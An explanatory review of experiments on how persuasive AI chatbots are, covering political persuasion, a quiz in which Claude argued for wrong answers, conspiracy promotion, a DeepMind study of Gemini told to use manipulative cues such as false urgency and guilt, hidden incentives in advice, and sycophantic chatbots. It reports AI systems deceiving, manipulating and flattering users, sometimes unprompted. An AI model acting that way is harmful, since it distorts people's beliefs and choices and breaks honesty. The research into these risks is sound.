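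In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again. About two-thirds of the people from the first three experiments (2,782) rated the policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, leaving the AI 1.5 points ahead. Some real persuasion had therefore taken place, but 86% of the AI's effect had gone. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect.

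### Whether listeners end up better informed

Policy questions rarely have a correct answer, so these experiments can't show whether people's beliefs became more accurate. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a quiz. The 888 quiz takers answered ten two-option questions on trivia, common illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and knew only that their partner could be either and might not be helpful.

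For each question, the computer randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for, so they, like the quiz takers, had a stake in the outcome.

| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right option | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
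| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude helped people more than the humans did when it argued for the truth and harmed them more when it argued against it. If it argued for the right answer in a share q of cases, the average change in accuracy would be

12.2q − 15.1(1 − q)

which is positive only when q is above about 55%. Below that, people would do better to take the quiz alone. The calculation assumes that they would trust an unreliable partner as much as a reliable one, which is doubtful.

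Deceptive arguments changed accuracy by more points than truthful ones, but they had more room to do so because people who took the quiz alone got about 70% right. Truthful arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 of a possible 29.8 points, or 41%. Deceptive ones lowered it by 15.1 of a possible 70.2 points, or 22%. By this measure, truthful arguments were more effective, though not nearly enough to protect people from deceptive ones.

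People became warier of the AI. Claude's lead over humans in getting people to choose its answer started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question, though the decline was clear only when it argued for wrong answers. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues found that after people had confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, they accepted its later suggestions 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Rejecting a human partner's false argument made almost no difference. This drop in trust depends on people knowing an answer well enough to recognize that the AI is wrong.

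In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 also misled people more successfully than humans had, but it had no reliable advantage when it argued for the truth. The human figures came from the first experiment, so the comparison between DeepSeek and humans was not randomized.

Liu and colleagues think Claude's confident manner contributed to its success, because it used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and people complied more when such words were common. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation on newer models. Their AI persuaders used fewer such words than the humans did, and adjusting for them didn't reduce the AI's lead. Confident wording may matter more in a two-minute chat about a trivia question than in a long political argument, but neither study varied it on purpose.

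### Conspiracy theories

A belief that the moon landings were faked can matter much more to someone than a quiz answer, and many psychologists doubted that facts could shift such beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in a wide range of conspiracy theories, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to theories about recent events, for which a model may have fewer established facts to draw on.

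Models can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories as well as to doubt them, so these results don't show that people will side with the evidence whenever someone presents it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both directions in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They conclude that people are not inherently less susceptible to an AI that misleads them than to one that informs them. The quiz experiment had much the same result with less emotional questions.

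Truth did have some advantages. Arguing against a theory produced more very large changes in belief than arguing for one, and a later correction could undo the effect of promoting a theory. The researchers also asked people to write mock social media posts. Conversations that debunked a theory improved these posts considerably, but conversations that promoted one had little effect, so people may report more belief in a theory without being ready to spread it.

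The developer's choices also mattered a great deal. Instructing the models to provide only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote them. Such an instruction protects people only if whoever deploys the model chooses to include it.

Two studies suggest that the AI's arguments matter more than any belief that a computer is neutral or unusually well informed. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations also work when people take the AI for a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, go further and conclude that, for theories about health, chatbots succeed despite being recognised as AI.

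### Why an earlier summary found no difference

Before these newer comparisons with experts, the combined evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. To combine results measured on different scales, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction. A difference of 10 points with a standard deviation of 25 gives a g of about 0.4.

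The pooled g was 0.02 in favour of AI, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25, a difference of 0.02 would be half a point. But about 76% of the variation between the results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average describes few of the studies well.

Part of this variation comes from what the studies measured. Four of the 12 comparisons measured a change in attitude, three measured support for a policy, one measured agreement with propaganda, one measured an intention to act, and one, the quiz, measured what people did. The other two used people's ratings of how effective a message seemed, which reflect their judgment of the text more than their beliefs.

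Converting every result to g hides these differences but doesn't remove them. In the quiz, people chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the human's 59.9% of the time, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. This is a moderate effect of 0.38 standard deviations if one averages each person's ten answers, but a small effect of about 0.16 if one counts every answer separately, because single yes-or-no outcomes vary much more than averages do.

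The studies were also old for this field. Hölbling and colleagues ended their search in May 2025, and five of the comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. The researchers tried to explain the differences between results with a statistical model that combined the AI system, the topic and the format. In that model, AI did better against humans in conversations than in single messages, but GPT-3 also appeared more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The researchers acknowledge that twelve results are too few to test so many explanations at once. The meta-analysis is a fair summary of the early research, but it is weak evidence on whether a 2026 model can be more persuasive than a human in conversation.

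### Belief change during a conversation

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation don't show when someone changed their mind. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for a new rating after every message from GPT-5. The model always argued against the person's initial position. Some people discussed standard debate topics, such as whether social media make people stupid, and others discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one.

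The researchers sorted 84 of these sequences into two groups. In one, 44 people moved by about 4 points on average. In the other, 40 people moved by about 44 points, with a large shift early in the conversation and a partial return later. Reporting only the overall average of about 23 points might lead readers to think everyone had become somewhat less sure, when about half had barely moved.

The two groups may be less distinct than they sound, because the sorting method divides any data into as many groups as the researchers ask for, even if people lie along a continuous range. Repeated ratings may also change the conversation, because rating a belief every minute or two gives people more occasion to think about it. Comparing people who gave repeated ratings with people who gave only a first and last rating would help show how much this matters.

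Moore and colleagues also labelled GPT-5's messages for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. Messages that relied more on authority, for example by citing what a doctor had said, tended to be less persuasive. This correlation came from only 32 people and was barely significant, but the researchers found one in the same direction in 750 debates from an earlier study. Neither result shows that appeals to authority caused the difference.

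GPT-5 was more persuasive than a control conversation on both standard topics and personal decisions. The result for personal decisions, which are closer to what people ask chatbots for advice about, suggests that the effect isn't limited to politics. However, based on the reported sample sizes, the control group appears to have had only about nine people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Moore and colleagues mainly wanted the ratings so they could test simulated listeners against them, and ordinary language models acting as listeners failed to reproduce the human pattern.

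### Elections and the limits of paid attention

Some conversation experiments measure candidate preference, an outcome that campaigns care about. In 2025, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates during an election campaign. According to Simon's summary in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video adverts do.

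An advert, however, can reach people who never asked to see it. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that persuading people is now easy compared with getting their attention. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign would have to find people willing to do so for free. If a conversation moves opinions by 13 points but only one voter in 100 has it, the average shift across all voters is 0.13 points. An advert that moves people by half a point and reaches half of all voters produces an average shift of 0.25 points.

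The cost of reaching people also limits how much money cheap AI-generated text can save. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75 once the cost of finding an audience is included, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

Participants who sign up for paid surveys may also be unusually willing to read long messages, which matters if the AI's advantage comes from the amount it writes. Someone texting while cooking dinner might skim or ignore a 294-word reply, and a shorter message might work better. Hackenburg and colleagues found the AI ahead in nearly all the subgroups they examined, but everyone in those subgroups had agreed to take part.

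The text format also suited the AI. Canvassers normally work face to face, where they can see a person's reaction and use their voice. In the experiments they had to type, couldn't paste in prepared answers, and couldn't start a reply while waiting for the other person's message. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but they may have slowed the canvassers down. The result doesn't show that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a canvasser talking to someone face to face.

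AI still seems to persuade people when it speaks aloud. In a small part of the study by Moore and colleagues, 24 people spoke with GPT-5 through a synthetic voice, and it persuaded them more than a control conversation did. They could also read a transcript as they talked, and the researchers did not compare the AI with a human speaker.

Every human persuader in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues was a stranger to the person they were trying to persuade. Outside the laboratory, much persuasion comes from friends, relatives and doctors, whose messages may work because the recipient already trusts the sender. A chatbot that is more persuasive than an anonymous debating champion might still be less persuasive than a short message from a relative.

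## Measuring manipulation: how often it is tried and whether it works

In a Google DeepMind study of Gemini 3 Pro published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues measured both how often the model attempted manipulation (propensity) and how people changed as a result (efficacy). They measured attempts because a change in opinion doesn't show whether a chatbot used sound evidence or a manipulative tactic such as a false deadline. They also measured the effects because listeners may ignore such tactics.

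They ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India.

### Three tasks and three conditions

In the policy task, people considered an issue in their own country, such as a single minimum wage for all of India. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between two made-up funds, one steady and one risky. In the health task, they chose between two made-up supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that worked within 20 minutes but often left people groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

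Participants were randomly assigned to one of three conditions. In the first two, they exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. In the first, the model was also instructed to use specific manipulative cues. In the second, it was not asked to use the cues and was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. In the third, participants had no chatbot and read six cards that favoured one side.

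The eight cues were:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- blaming or maligning an out-group
- making people doubt their own perception
- making people doubt the people and institutions around them
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates a danger or makes one up, so a plain warning about side effects does not count.

Everyone rated their belief or preference from 0 to 100 before and after. If the chatbot or the cards were against a person's initial leaning, the researchers recorded whether the person changed sides by crossing 50. For everyone else, they recorded whether the belief strengthened by at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80. These cut-offs make the results easy to count but discard information about how far people moved, since going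 from 5 to 45 doesn't count as changing sides even though going from 49 to 51 does.

People then received two requests to act. One was to commit in principle to signing a petition or consulting a financial or health adviser. The other was to donate part of a bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra bonus on their chosen investment, or give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement.

### Reading an odds ratio

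Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 30% of people change sides after talking to a chatbot and 20% do so after reading cards. The odds ratio is

(0.30 / 0.70) / (0.20 / 0.80) = 0.429 / 0.25 = 1.71

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the chatbot and the cards. If 20% of people changed sides with the cards, a ratio of 1.71 would mean that 30% did with the chatbot, which is 50% more people, not 71% more. The same ratio can describe very different gaps, depending on how many people changed sides with the cards. If 60% did, it would mean 72% with the chatbot, a gap of 12 percentage points. If 2% did, it would mean 3.4%, a gap of 1.4 points.

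### Results in the three domains

The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts to make them easier to compare. People who could change sides and people whose beliefs could strengthen are separate groups.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with covert goal only | Chatbot told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
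| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
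| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Both versions of the chatbot changed beliefs about policy more than the cards did and led more people to sign the petition, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. Both also had large effects on investment choices, and more people staked their bonus. Requests for a financial adviser hardly changed.

The two versions of the chatbot differed reliably on only three of the twelve outcomes: strengthened belief in finance, and both belief measures in health. The cues may also have helped on the other nine, since the version instructed to use them came out ahead on all twelve, though sometimes only slightly. For changing sides on policy, its lead was about 3 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 9, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

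In health, the chatbot with only a covert goal did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics may have made the model stick closely to its instructions and become less engaging. Participants rated this version's helpfulness 2.7 out of 5 in health, compared with 3.9 in finance and 4.3 in policy.

The cards also differed between domains. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and strengthened the beliefs of 58% of people, while the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions and strengthened the beliefs of only 17%. This difference affects the odds ratios, which all compare the chatbot with the cards. When instructed to use cues, the chatbot strengthened the beliefs of 59% of people in health and 49% in finance, but its odds ratio was 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance. Much of its apparent strength in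 finance came from the weak cards, though finance also had the highest share of people who changed sides.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to whether the chatbot had been instructed to manipulate them. In the policy task, the two versions scored 4.25 and 4.24 for helpfulness, and the one instructed to manipulate scored only slightly lower for balance (3.50 vs. 3.70). In the health task, participants rated the manipulative version as more helpful.

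India differed reliably from the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the US and the UK differed reliably from each other in 5 of 12. In the policy and health tasks, people in India were more likely to commit to an action, both in principle and with money, but less likely to report a strengthened belief. These comparisons combine all three conditions, including the cards, and the policies and funds varied by country, so the differences don't show that a chatbot manipulates people in India more easily. They do show that findings from one country may not hold in another.

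### How often the model used the cues

In the policy task, 30.3% of the chatbot's replies contained at least one manipulative cue when it had instructions to use them, and 8.8% did when it had only the covert goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, attacks on an out-group and appeals to guilt. The 8.8% figure is arguably more worrying, since a company could give a chatbot a sales target without asking it to manipulate anyone.

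A rate per reply can make exposure look rarer than it is. If cues occurred independently, a person who received five replies would have a 37% chance (1 − 0.912⁵) of seeing at least one under the covert goal, and an 84% chance under explicit instructions. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.

An LLM judge counted the attempts at manipulation. It was right 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by outside experts. On harder cases, drawn from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched the labels of ordinary people only 57% of the time. Experts agreed more with the judge than with ordinary people, but their agreement with the judge was still only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The exact rates are therefore doubtful. The judge is still selective, since it flagged 1.9% of replies in simulated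 dialogues where the model only had to help someone decide.

The share of replies with cues was also higher when a language model played the participant, rising to 64.5% with explicit instructions and 22.3% with the covert goal. Akbulut and colleagues think simulated participants behave differently from real ones. But the researchers could also prompt the chatbot to act more adversarially when no real person was listening, so the simulated users may not account for the whole increase.

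### Why more attempts did not mean more success

In the policy task, instructions to use manipulative cues more than tripled their frequency, but the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%. One likely reason is that both versions argued for one side throughout, so ordinary argument may have caused most of the changes. The researchers call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because it counts everyone who changed sides, whether a manipulative cue or a good reason convinced them.

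Some cues may also put people off. Akbulut and colleagues found that some cues were associated with more belief change and others with less. But as with the strategies that Chen and colleagues scored, nobody assigned the cues at random. The chatbot may use an effective cue mainly on people who are hard to persuade, which would make the cue look less effective than it is.

For example, suppose half the participants are stubborn and half are open-minded, and that without fear appeals 20% of the stubborn and 60% of the open-minded change sides. A fear appeal raises the rate by 5 percentage points in either group, but the chatbot uses it on 40% of the stubborn and only 10% of the open-minded. Among people who hear a fear appeal, 33% change sides, compared with 44% of the others, so fear appeals appear to lower the rate by 11 points even though they raise it by 5 in each group.

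The comparison between the two versions avoids this problem, because the researchers assigned them at random. But the versions may have differed in more than the cues, since the covert-goal version was also told not to deceive. The researchers also counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the judge, so it is unknown how many more the chatbot used in the health conversations. Those conversations showed the largest difference between the versions in the study, with explicit instructions raising the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%. The finding that frequency doesn't predict success therefore rests mainly on one model discussing one kind of topic.

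Even so, the result suggests that safety tests that only count attempts can mislead. If a developer retrained a chatbot and its cue rate fell from 30% to 9%, such a test would show a large improvement. Yet going by the policy results, the chatbot would still get 46% of opponents to change sides, compared with 31% of those who read cards. Akbulut and colleagues had considered that if cues and outcomes were strongly linked, developers could use cue counts to estimate a model's impact before release. Their results give little support for using cue counts this way. Google DeepMind's (2026) exploratory threshold for manipulation concerns systematic changes in beliefs and behaviour, so a cue count alone couldn't show whether a model had reached it.

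Counting attempts is a reasonable way to find out what a model will try to do. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports August 2025 results in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models tried to persuade almost every time on controversial and conspiracy topics. The models rarely declined, but counting attempts doesn't measure how many people they would convince. An attempt that exploits someone's guilt is objectionable even if it fails, on the view that manipulation harms people by weakening their reasoning.

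### Small stakes and invented products

For ethical reasons, the researchers could not let the chatbot talk people into anything that would really hurt them, so the most participants could lose was a bonus of a few dollars. People may guard their savings more carefully than a bonus, or they may be easier to frighten when the danger is real, so the results could either overstate or understate how well manipulation works when more is at stake.

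The comparison was fair because nobody had heard of the invented products, but this also meant that people couldn't check them as they normally would. A real investor can look up a fund or ask a friend. In the policy task, the researchers even barred people from leaving the browser window, so that they wouldn't discover that the campaign groups did not exist. There was also no right answer about which invented supplement to choose, so the study measures how readily people moved in the direction the chatbot was steering them, but not whether they made a worse decision.

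### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

People often ask a chatbot for advice without expecting it to try to persuade them. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the US and UK each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Before and after the conversation, they rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

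The chatbot had six versions. Four had a hidden incentive, either harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, or prosocial, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. The instructions for pursuing the incentive were otherwise the same. At each turn, these versions could use one of three randomly drawn tactics, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, or none. The other two versions were neutral assistants that gave pros and cons. Half of the versions in each group also received the person's profile, including personality scores and moral values.

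Across all six versions, ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points. This is similar in size to the biggest effects in the political experiments but not comparable to them, because Shen and colleagues ignored the direction of each change. A rise of 10 and a fall of 10 average to 10 instead of zero, so random variation in how people use a slider counts as change. If each rating varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10, and nobody was persuaded, the average change would still be about 11 points. With direction included, the paper's figures imply a net change of only about 3 points.

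Shen and colleagues also do not report the average change for each version, which would show how much the incentives added. The closest result is that people whose chatbot had a harmful incentive were "twice as likely" to move towards the harmful belief, but this is based on an odds ratio of 2.01. If 30% would otherwise have moved that way, that ratio would raise the share to 46%, not the 60% that "twice as likely" implies. The result is still good evidence that a hidden incentive can steer advice, and a smaller run with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people produced changes of nearly the same overall size.

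The researchers then ran detection prompts from four earlier projects on all the conversations. Of nine scores for manipulation, dishonesty or persuasiveness, eight had almost no correlation with how far people's ratings moved. The exception, a general 1-to-5 rating of persuasiveness, had a weak correlation of 0.14. This result, from a different model and more ordinary topics, supports the finding that how often manipulation is tried is separate from whether it works. However, the comparison made a correlation harder to find because it also counted random changes and moves away from the chatbot's goal as belief change.

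Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the first rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.46 for GPT-4o and between 0.38 and 0.44 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Adding the person's profile noticeably improved only DeepSeek's predictions.

These correlations make the predictions look more useful than they are. Predicting no change for every participant would give an average error of 15.7 points. GPT-4o's average error was 14.3 points, DeepSeek's 15.6, Gemini's 15.9 and Llama's 16.6. All four beat the no-change guess on a score that penalises large errors more heavily, so they could partly predict who would change a lot. But some of that may come from the first rating alone, since a person who starts at 95 has little room to go up and plenty to come down.

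## Experiments on agreeable, reassuring and conversational chatbots

In most persuasion experiments, researchers give a chatbot a position and measure how far people move towards it. But a chatbot can also agree with what a person already believes. If someone thinks they did nothing wrong in a quarrel with their sister and the chatbot agrees, a study that only counts changes of mind would record no effect. The person may still become surer that they were right, put off apologising and go back to the chatbot after the next quarrel.

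Researchers usually call chatbots that agree with users sycophantic, but "agreeable" describes most of the chatbots in these experiments more accurately, because some of the users are right.

### How often chatbots side with the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with people before testing any effect on users. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a dispute and readers judge whether they were in the wrong. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open models. The researchers tested them between March and August 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

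The Decoder, an AI news site, describes one of the cases, in which someone asked whether it was okay to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that the park had no bins because visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, not a relative increase. On the advice questions, people affirmed the user 39% of the time and the models scored 48 higher, which is 87% if the 48 are percentage points and 58% if they are a relative increase. The forum posts support the first reading, because people's rate there was 0% and the models' was 51%, and no relative increase from 0% could produce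 51%.

The researchers calculated these approval rates using only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action, because human checkers agreed reliably only on those two labels. The typical model took an explicit side in 885 of its 3,027 replies to the advice questions. If it approved in 87% of those, it explicitly approved in about a quarter of all its replies. The models still approved far more often than people when the researchers counted the remaining replies in other ways.

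The forum result is harder to interpret because it doesn't show whether the models were lenient or just poor judges. The researchers chose only posts in which readers had blamed the writer, so the human rate of 0% follows from the selection. The models cleared 51% of the writers, but they had to choose between two verdicts, and a coin toss would also have cleared about half.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) presented 1,591 quarrels to GPT-5.4-mini from each party's side, which helps to separate leniency from poor judgement. Without special instructions, the model cleared both parties 24.6% of the time, close to the 25% expected from independent coin tosses. When instructed to please the user, it cleared both parties 62.7% of the time, so it must have strongly favoured whoever was telling the story. For ordinary chatbots, the advice questions are better evidence of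 leniency, because people affirmed some of those users and not others.

### A single conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum in which readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They then read either GPT-4o's approving reply or a version that disapproved. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. An October 2025 preprint with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), covered only the first and third experiments, with 1,604 people, and gave the gap between models and people as 50%.

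The table shows the estimated difference between people who received approval and people who received disapproval. The scales ran from 1 to 7, except for trust, which ran from 0 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source also varied (801 people) | Own dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
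| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The researchers also express these effects as percentages, such as a 62% rise in conviction in the first experiment. This figure depends on the scale starting at 1. If the same seven answers had been numbered from 0 to 6, the rise would have been about 89%. A shift of two points out of a possible six is easier to interpret and is large for a single reply.

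People also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. After a disapproving reply from the chatbot, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one. The approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference. These messages are closer to behaviour than ratings are, although writing an apology in a survey is easier than sending one. People did not seem to notice the bias, since they called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one.

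In the imagined disputes, approval moved people away from the forum's judgement. The third experiment, which used real conflicts, had no such standard to compare against, and some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right. One chatbot approved of everyone and the other condemned everyone, whatever the facts of the conflict. The researchers had also deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, where opinions are easier to shift.

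Another problem is the lack of a neutral chatbot. In the third experiment, conviction averaged about 5.2 with approval and 4.2 with disapproval, but it's unclear whether approval raised it or disapproval lowered it. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

### Agreement compared with neutrality

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. The team, which includes the three researchers who had tested training for warmth, ran five studies with 3,075 people in the US between January and April 2026. All the chatbots used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, with different instructions. The agreeable one supported the user's views, while the neutral one set out several perspectives without taking a side. Because GPT-4o tends to affirm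 people anyway, a second step removed affirming language from the neutral replies.

In the first study, 228 people wanted much more emotional support and recognition from a friend or relative than from a chatbot, but about the same amount of practical advice from each. Then 391 other people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot and rated its support. The agreeable chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73), but not reliably higher for practical advice. Like Hedges' g, d measures a difference in standard deviations. With a d of 0.73, a random person from the agreeable group would give a higher rating than a random person from the neutral group about 70% of the time.

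In the third study, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the chatbots and then predicted how a conversation about it with a particular friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had used the agreeable chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. People in three of the groups each had up to 12 conversations with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth group had no chatbot. The conversations were about possibly unwise choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. On a seven-point scale, people with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 on average, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one (d = 0.20).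 With one person picked at random from each of these two groups, the person with the agreeable chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time.

One of the study's four main outcomes differed reliably between these two groups. People usually preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the group with the agreeable chatbot. The agreeable chatbot had no reliable effect on how well people felt others understood them, their intellectual humility or how favourably they compared themselves with the average person.

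Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, though the researchers had registered it in advance. They measured it in the weekly surveys. People without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, so the study can't show whether the agreeable chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

Ibrahim and colleagues think that a chatbot's effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot. With the agreeable chatbot, this gap was 0.13 points. The change in the gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But the researchers did not assign the gap at random, and one of the two ratings used to calculate it is how well people feel their friends understand them. Someone who has had a bad week with friends may report both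 a smaller gap and less satisfaction, whatever the chatbot did.

In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, the researchers tested whether an agreeable chatbot turns people against the friends they complain about. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the agreeable chatbot blamed the other person no more than people who used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This suggests that some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves, although the two teams asked different questions.

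In the last of the five studies, 500 people tried unlabeled agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots for three turns each, then chose one to continue with. About 55% chose the agreeable chatbot, compared with the 33% expected by chance, and about 45% chose one of the other two. People who chose the agreeable chatbot were more likely than others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

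### Accuracy and approval

A taste for agreement would matter less if people could tell when an agreeable chatbot was unreliable. Naveed and Fain tested the same four versions of GPT-5.4-mini both on questions with known answers and on real users. Apart from the default, which had no added instructions, each version had a persona set by its system prompt:

- The objective persona put accuracy before agreement, pointed out errors and kept its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it.
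- The soft-sycophantic persona affirmed the user first and raised any concerns gently.
- The hard-sycophantic persona never told users they were wrong, even when it had reason to think so.

The researchers measured accuracy under pressure with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions. After the model answered, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The researchers tested general knowledge separately, without this pressure.

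In the first user study, 200 people each discussed three proposals with one persona. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. In the second study, 198 other people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one persona. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the emails from 0 to 5 without information about which persona had given the feedback.

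| Measure | Objective | Default | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, no pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Correct after pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Respect, compared with objective (5-point scale) | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction, compared with objective (5-point scale) | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Discussions that changed the opinion rating | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
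| Discussions that lowered confidence | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Average improvement in emails | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The personas did equally well on general knowledge, so the instructions changed how the model responded to disagreement rather than what it knew. Users found the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, and trusted it less than the default. The three more agreeable personas received similar ratings, although their accuracy under pressure ranged from 9% to 60%. A developer looking only at ratings would have had no reason to prefer the most accurate of the three.

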